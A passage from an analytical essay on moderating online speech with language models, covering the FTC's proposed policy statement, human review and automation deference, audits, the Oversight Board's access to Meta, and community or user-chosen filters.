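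The proposal could affect attempts to make models fairer. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that the FTC said companies might break the law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. A developer that taught its model to stop treating African American English as offensive could reply that this made the model more accurate, but it would have to consider whether the FTC would agree.

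Supporters see this as ordinary consumer protection. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems matters to consumers because people rely on these systems for financial, legal and medical help. The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that the proposal emphasizes disclosure and does not ban steering outright. If companies responded by publishing their models' norms, users would have fairer warning than they do now.

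Critics doubt that the FTC should judge which answers are distorted. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the FTC identified no deceived consumers and ignored the Supreme Court's decisions protecting video games and platforms' moderation. Calvert adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board had measured models' reluctance to criticize repressive governments.

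The critics' First Amendment argument seems strong when the dispute is about a matter of opinion. It is weaker if a company advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favour one party, because the government may punish false advertising. Most disputes about a model's norms will probably fall between these cases, and the FTC would have to decide which answers count as accurate before it could call the others distorted.

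BCLP points out that policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency issues. This one was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 31 July 2026, but it could influence models anyway. Rhode Island's book distributor stopped selling the listed titles without waiting for a prosecution, and an AI company might similarly retrain a model to avoid an investigation. Its users would see different answers and might never learn why.

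## What would make the delegation accountable?

Unexplained changes to a model's norms would be a problem even if the model made fewer mistakes. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that people should judge moderation by its legitimacy, meaning whether a platform can justify its power over speech to the people subject to it. No constitution or election gives a platform this power, so the platform has to earn acceptance in other ways.

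Part of the argument is that accuracy has no clear meaning when informed people disagree. At least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases the U.S. Supreme Court decided in the two decades to June 2024. Researchers score models against human labels, so on a disputed post the score shows only whether the model's answer matched the majority label. Huang adds that a system with 99.99% accuracy would still be troubling if most of its mistakes affected gay users or a racial minority.

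### Easy cases and hard cases

In an easy case, the post clearly breaks a rule or clearly doesn't. In such cases, users want a correct decision quickly, and the public needs statistics on how the system performs. Huang describes several things that can make a case hard. One is missing facts. "William is such a Cheesehead" is affectionate if William supports the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may recognize it as a wartime slur. Another is a vague rule. Facebook removed a post over a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, under a policy that never explained what counted as "support" or "praise".

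Rules can also conflict. Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because its rules prohibited child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance. And sometimes applying a rule literally gives a bad result. Facebook took down a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the rule but overturned it because it violated Facebook's own values and human rights law.

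Huang wants hard cases to be decided with good reasons and a chance for users to take part. The table's ratings of four kinds of moderator are Huang's judgments, not measurements.

| Moderator | Accuracy, easy cases | Speed, easy cases | Quality of reasons, hard cases | User participation, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | High | Superior | Low | Low |
| Language models | High | High | Medium | High |
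| Ordinary reviewers | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Expert reviewers | Superior | Low | Superior | Medium |

Huang would therefore keep classifiers for categories they already handle well, such as pirated material. Language models would look for hard cases in areas like hate speech, give reviewers background, draft explanations and talk with users who object. People would decide the hard cases, and experts would take the most important ones.

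Cost is still one reason not to use language models everywhere. Majumdar and colleagues paid roughly a cent a post to run Gemini 3.5 with a long policy. At that price, checking the 37 billion videos uploaded to TikTok in three months would cost $370 million. If classifiers sent only 2% of them to the model, the cost would be $7.4 million. Prices may fall, though, and Meta has already given language models much of the work that Huang would leave to people.

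### Do users mainly want fewer mistakes?

A photographer whose heron post is removed probably wants it restored more than she wants a thoughtful explanation. Most moderation cases are easy, so a platform might help more people by correcting simple misreadings than by improving its reasoning about hard cases such as napalm photographs. Huang accepts that accuracy comes first in easy cases, which narrows the disagreement considerably.

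Some evidence suggests that process matters too. Huang cites research in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. He also cites work in which people accepted algorithms more readily when they understood them and had some control. These findings don't show that people would accept more wrongful removals in exchange for better treatment.

Legitimacy is also easy to fake if a platform measures it by asking users whether they are satisfied. Huang thinks a model's imperfect explanations can still convince people and leave them generally satisfied. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision would make users more satisfied and less likely to appeal, so a platform needs to report its errors as well as users' opinions of the process.

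### Publishing the prompt and the model version

EFF wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation. Wisniak wants the law to require platforms to explain how their language models work and to publish accuracy rates. A platform could do this most concretely by publishing its prompt, the name and version of its model, and a dated record of every change.

Users could then see whether the prompt matched the public rules, and whether a sudden rise in removals followed a change of model. If the platform used a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, outsiders could also run the same prompt on their own posts. They couldn't do this with a private model like Meta's, so they would know the model's instructions but not how it behaved.

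In April 2018 Facebook published the internal guidelines its human moderators used, and since then it has kept a log of changes beside each policy, as Keydar and colleagues recount. Publishing a language model's prompt would take little more work.

The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps people evade the rules. This is a serious concern for fraud and spam, where organized groups have money at stake and can adapt quickly. The objection is weaker for opinions, because people who want to follow a rule against hateful speech also need to know what it covers. Secrecy doesn't prevent evasion either. CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, reports that people already use coded language, jokes and disclaimers to make hateful posts look harmless.

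A platform could publish its full instructions on hate speech and similar subjects while showing its fraud signals only to auditors. Meta accepted a similar compromise when it agreed to publish examples from its list of banned slurs.

### Testing dialects and languages before launch

Wisniak recommends that platforms test a model on different kinds of content, including difficult and culturally specific cases, and on different groups of people. EFF wants regular audits for bias, especially for conflict zones and languages with little training data.

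Checking about 1,150 permitted posts in a language is usually enough to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 4%. Doing this for 100 languages and dialects would take about 360 eight-hour shifts if three native speakers each spent 30 seconds on every post. Measuring missed abuse is harder because abuse is rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, finding 1,150 hateful posts by random sampling would mean reading about 400,000 posts. Testers would have to search for likely examples instead, and their search might miss some kinds of abuse too.

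EFF cites a 2025 report that found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. If the test labels have the same faults as the training labels, a biased model can pass even a well-funded test.

Language also changes after launch, especially in a crisis. The Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025) summarizes discussions among companies, academics and rights groups, some of whom wanted continuous monitoring for this reason. It also describes a case in which translation errors turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands. Platforms should therefore test posts in the original language as well.

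Academics have run many such tests on public models. Meta tests its own models before using them, but its claim of 13% fewer mistakes is an average. Aswad and colleagues urged the company to publish results showing how its models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Even with those results, someone would have to decide how large a gap in performance should delay a launch.

### Sending hard cases to people

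Every proposal for human review needs a way to choose which posts people should review. Huang describes several. A platform can use the model's probability for each verdict, ask the model the same question repeatedly and look for inconsistent answers, or ask the model how confident it is. Platforms already do some of this. TikTok, for example, sends its less certain decisions to human reviewers.

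If people review only the cases a model is uncertain about, they will miss its confident mistakes. Huang cites studies finding that language models tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty doesn't match disagreement among people. Suppose people review only posts scored between 0.5 and 0.95. If the model gives a friendly use of a slur a score of 0.97, the system will remove the post without human review. The platform would also need people to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

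Another method is to have a person and a model judge the same post separately and treat disagreement as a sign of a hard case. This catches some confident mistakes, but a person must judge every post it covers, so it suits appeals and samples better than ordinary traffic.

### Will the reviewer disagree with the model?

Human review protects a speaker only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the model. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flagged posts, 350 break no rule, and a reviewer who considers each post properly recognizes 80% of those 350. The table shows what happens if the reviewer sometimes accepts the model's verdict without thinking.

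| Share of verdicts the reviewer accepts automatically | Innocent posts cleared | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 70 |
| Half | 140 | 210 |
| 90% | 28 | 322 |

In the last row, the platform can truthfully say that a person reviewed every removal, though the review saved only 28 posts.

There are reasons to expect some deference. Crowdworkers in Sap and colleagues' experiment judged tweets in African American English less harshly when shown the likely dialect, and a verdict of "violates policy" is a much stronger hint than a dialect label. Huang also cites research in which GPT-3 produced fluent, persuasive explanations of hateful content, and warns that biased explanations can badly mislead people.

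Evidence from real decisions is weaker. Justin Fox seems never to have overruled ChatGPT to spare a humanities grant, but he was looking for grants to cancel, so deference may not explain his decisions. None of this evidence shows how often trained moderators overrule a language model.

A platform could run a fairly small test to measure how much the model's verdicts influence reviewers. It could take posts that experts had already judged permissible but the model had flagged, then show reviewers the model's verdict on some of them and hide it on others. If reviewers cleared 80% without the verdict and 60% with it, about 80 posts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would have to look like ordinary work, or reviewers might take more care than usual.

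Hiding the model's verdict until the reviewer has decided should reduce deference to it. The reviewer could then read the model's background information and change the decision, and the system would record both decisions. This would take longer, and reviewers already have little time. Huang puts the average human review at 10 to 30 seconds, or 960 to 2,880 posts in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If a platform sends more hard cases to the same number of people, each case gets less attention. Wisniak therefore pairs human oversight with more investment in moderators' training and welfare.

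Huang suggests that reviewers could save time by letting a model write the explanation after they decide. But the model would have to guess the reviewer's reasons. A reviewer could avoid this by noting the rule and the decisive fact in a sentence, which the model would expand for the user.

### Audits by outsiders

Platforms could do all of this and still publish only the flattering results. Keydar and colleagues propose independent regulators with expertise in AI, regular mandatory audits and public reports. An audit would test whether the model's decisions follow the written policy, which users cannot tell from the policy alone. Wisniak adds that platforms renting a model should negotiate the right to audit it, since the developer may hold information that the platform lacks.

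A useful audit would require a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. Auditors would also need to rerun the model after changing a word or the author's profile. Outsiders need permission or a legal right to test moderation systems because platforms don't sell access to them. The Oversight Board could run its test of political flyers without any company's cooperation because developers sell access to their chatbots.

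The EU's DSA provides part of that right by letting approved researchers obtain some non-public data from the largest platforms. Keydar and colleagues think the law still doesn't resolve the gap between written policies and automated enforcement, and they expect companies to resist audits by claiming that their models are intellectual property. Audits could also compromise users' privacy, because a sample of removed posts may include intimate pictures or false accusations of serious crimes. Auditors could inspect such material on the platform's own computers and publish only totals.

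Giving the job to a government creates a different risk. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussions warned that officials could influence moderation indirectly, by setting standards that companies then build into their models. EFF opposes laws that require automated moderation or dictate technical choices to favour particular speech. An auditor could have the power to demand data and publish error rates, but no say over individual posts. Even then, a company might change its model to please the auditor, so the auditor's criteria would need to be public.

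### The Oversight Board's access to Meta

The most significant outside review so far is the Oversight Board's research for its industry guidance. The research will draw on the Board's confidential early access to Meta's new moderation system. When the Board announced the research on 1 October 2026, it asked the public how language models compare with older systems, which cases should go to people, how to prevent bias and invented facts, and how companies should handle appeals and audits. It also asked for research on pictures, video, audio and languages with little training data.

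This is an advance on the Board's early cases, when Facebook wanted it to ignore how the company enforced its rules. Access during the rollout could also let the Board point out problems while they are still easy to fix. But Meta funds the Board and controls the access, and readers of the final report may be unable to tell what the Board saw but had to leave out. Meta had already kept one important figure out of the Board's decision on the Colombian police cartoon.

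The Oversight Board has some evidence of its influence on Meta. Its report *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says that Meta has carried out 75% of the Board's more than 300 nonbinding recommendations, though that figure counts a small clarification the same as a major reform. Meta has also given the Board additional funding, and the Board praised the company for accepting a level of independent scrutiny that others haven't.

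After Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without consulting its Oversight Board, a coalition of more than 250 members urged the Board to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition argued that Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, notes that the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. That could make the Board less dependent on one company, but it also gives the Board a reason to seem agreeable to future partners.

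None of this shows that the Board has softened its findings, and it has often ruled against Meta. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues that an oversight body shows it has avoided capture by publishing its decisions and explaining how it reaches them. By that test, the Board should publish the terms of its access, the size of any samples it examined and a list of the subjects Meta required it not to discuss. It could do this without helping people evade the rules.

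### Letting communities write the rules

An audit can show that a platform follows its rules, but the people subject to those rules may have had no part in writing them. Under community moderation, users write or enforce some of the rules. A platform might keep its bans on threats and illegal material, then let each community write the rest of the model's prompt and review a sample of its decisions. Members would keep learning from hard cases, which Neumann and colleagues fear they would stop doing if a model took over.

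Volunteers have run online communities in roughly this way for years, without language models. The Global Network Initiative reports that these communities' rules can reflect the dominant members' values and silence minorities. Rules that favour written sources or formal expertise, for instance, can exclude knowledge that people pass on in other ways. Volunteers also face a growing burden from AI-generated posts, and may drive away contributors by mistaking their writing for AI-generated text.

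X and Meta use a more limited form of community control called Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. To reduce bias, the system requires agreement among people with different views. A note usually doesn't lead to a post's removal, so the system restricts speech very little, but it would do nothing for someone who is receiving threats.

Some communities may prefer to build their own models. Wisniak points to projects such as Masakhane and Lelapa AI, which develop language technology for African languages, and says that smaller community-led models perform comparably to large ones in translation and in judging whether text is positive or negative. Those results are encouraging for languages that big companies neglect, but they don't show that the models can moderate well.

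### Letting users choose a moderator

Users could also choose their own filters. Wisniak recommends tools that let people customize what they see, and separately advises platforms to use several language models so that they don't depend on one developer. A platform could combine the two ideas by offering filters from different organizations. One reader might choose a filter that hides all slurs, while another might choose one that recognizes reclaimed uses. Bluesky already lets users subscribe to labelling services that other people run.

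Personal filters would suit hard cases, because two people who disagree about a joke wouldn't need the same answer. They would also help new norms spread, since a post that one filter hid could still reach readers who used another. But a personal filter can't restore a post that the platform has removed for everyone. It also doesn't fully protect the target of a false accusation, who may hide the post while neighbours and employers still read it.

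Personal filters also pose a privacy risk. A person's choices may reveal their religion, sexuality or politics, and Wisniak warns that personalized moderation can enable profiling and surveillance. Running a small model on the user's phone would keep some of that information from the platform.

Most users may never change their filter. If 90% keep the platform's default and it hides a post, the author loses 90% of the potential audience, however many other filters are available. The platform would still have to publish, test and audit the default as carefully as if it were the only one.
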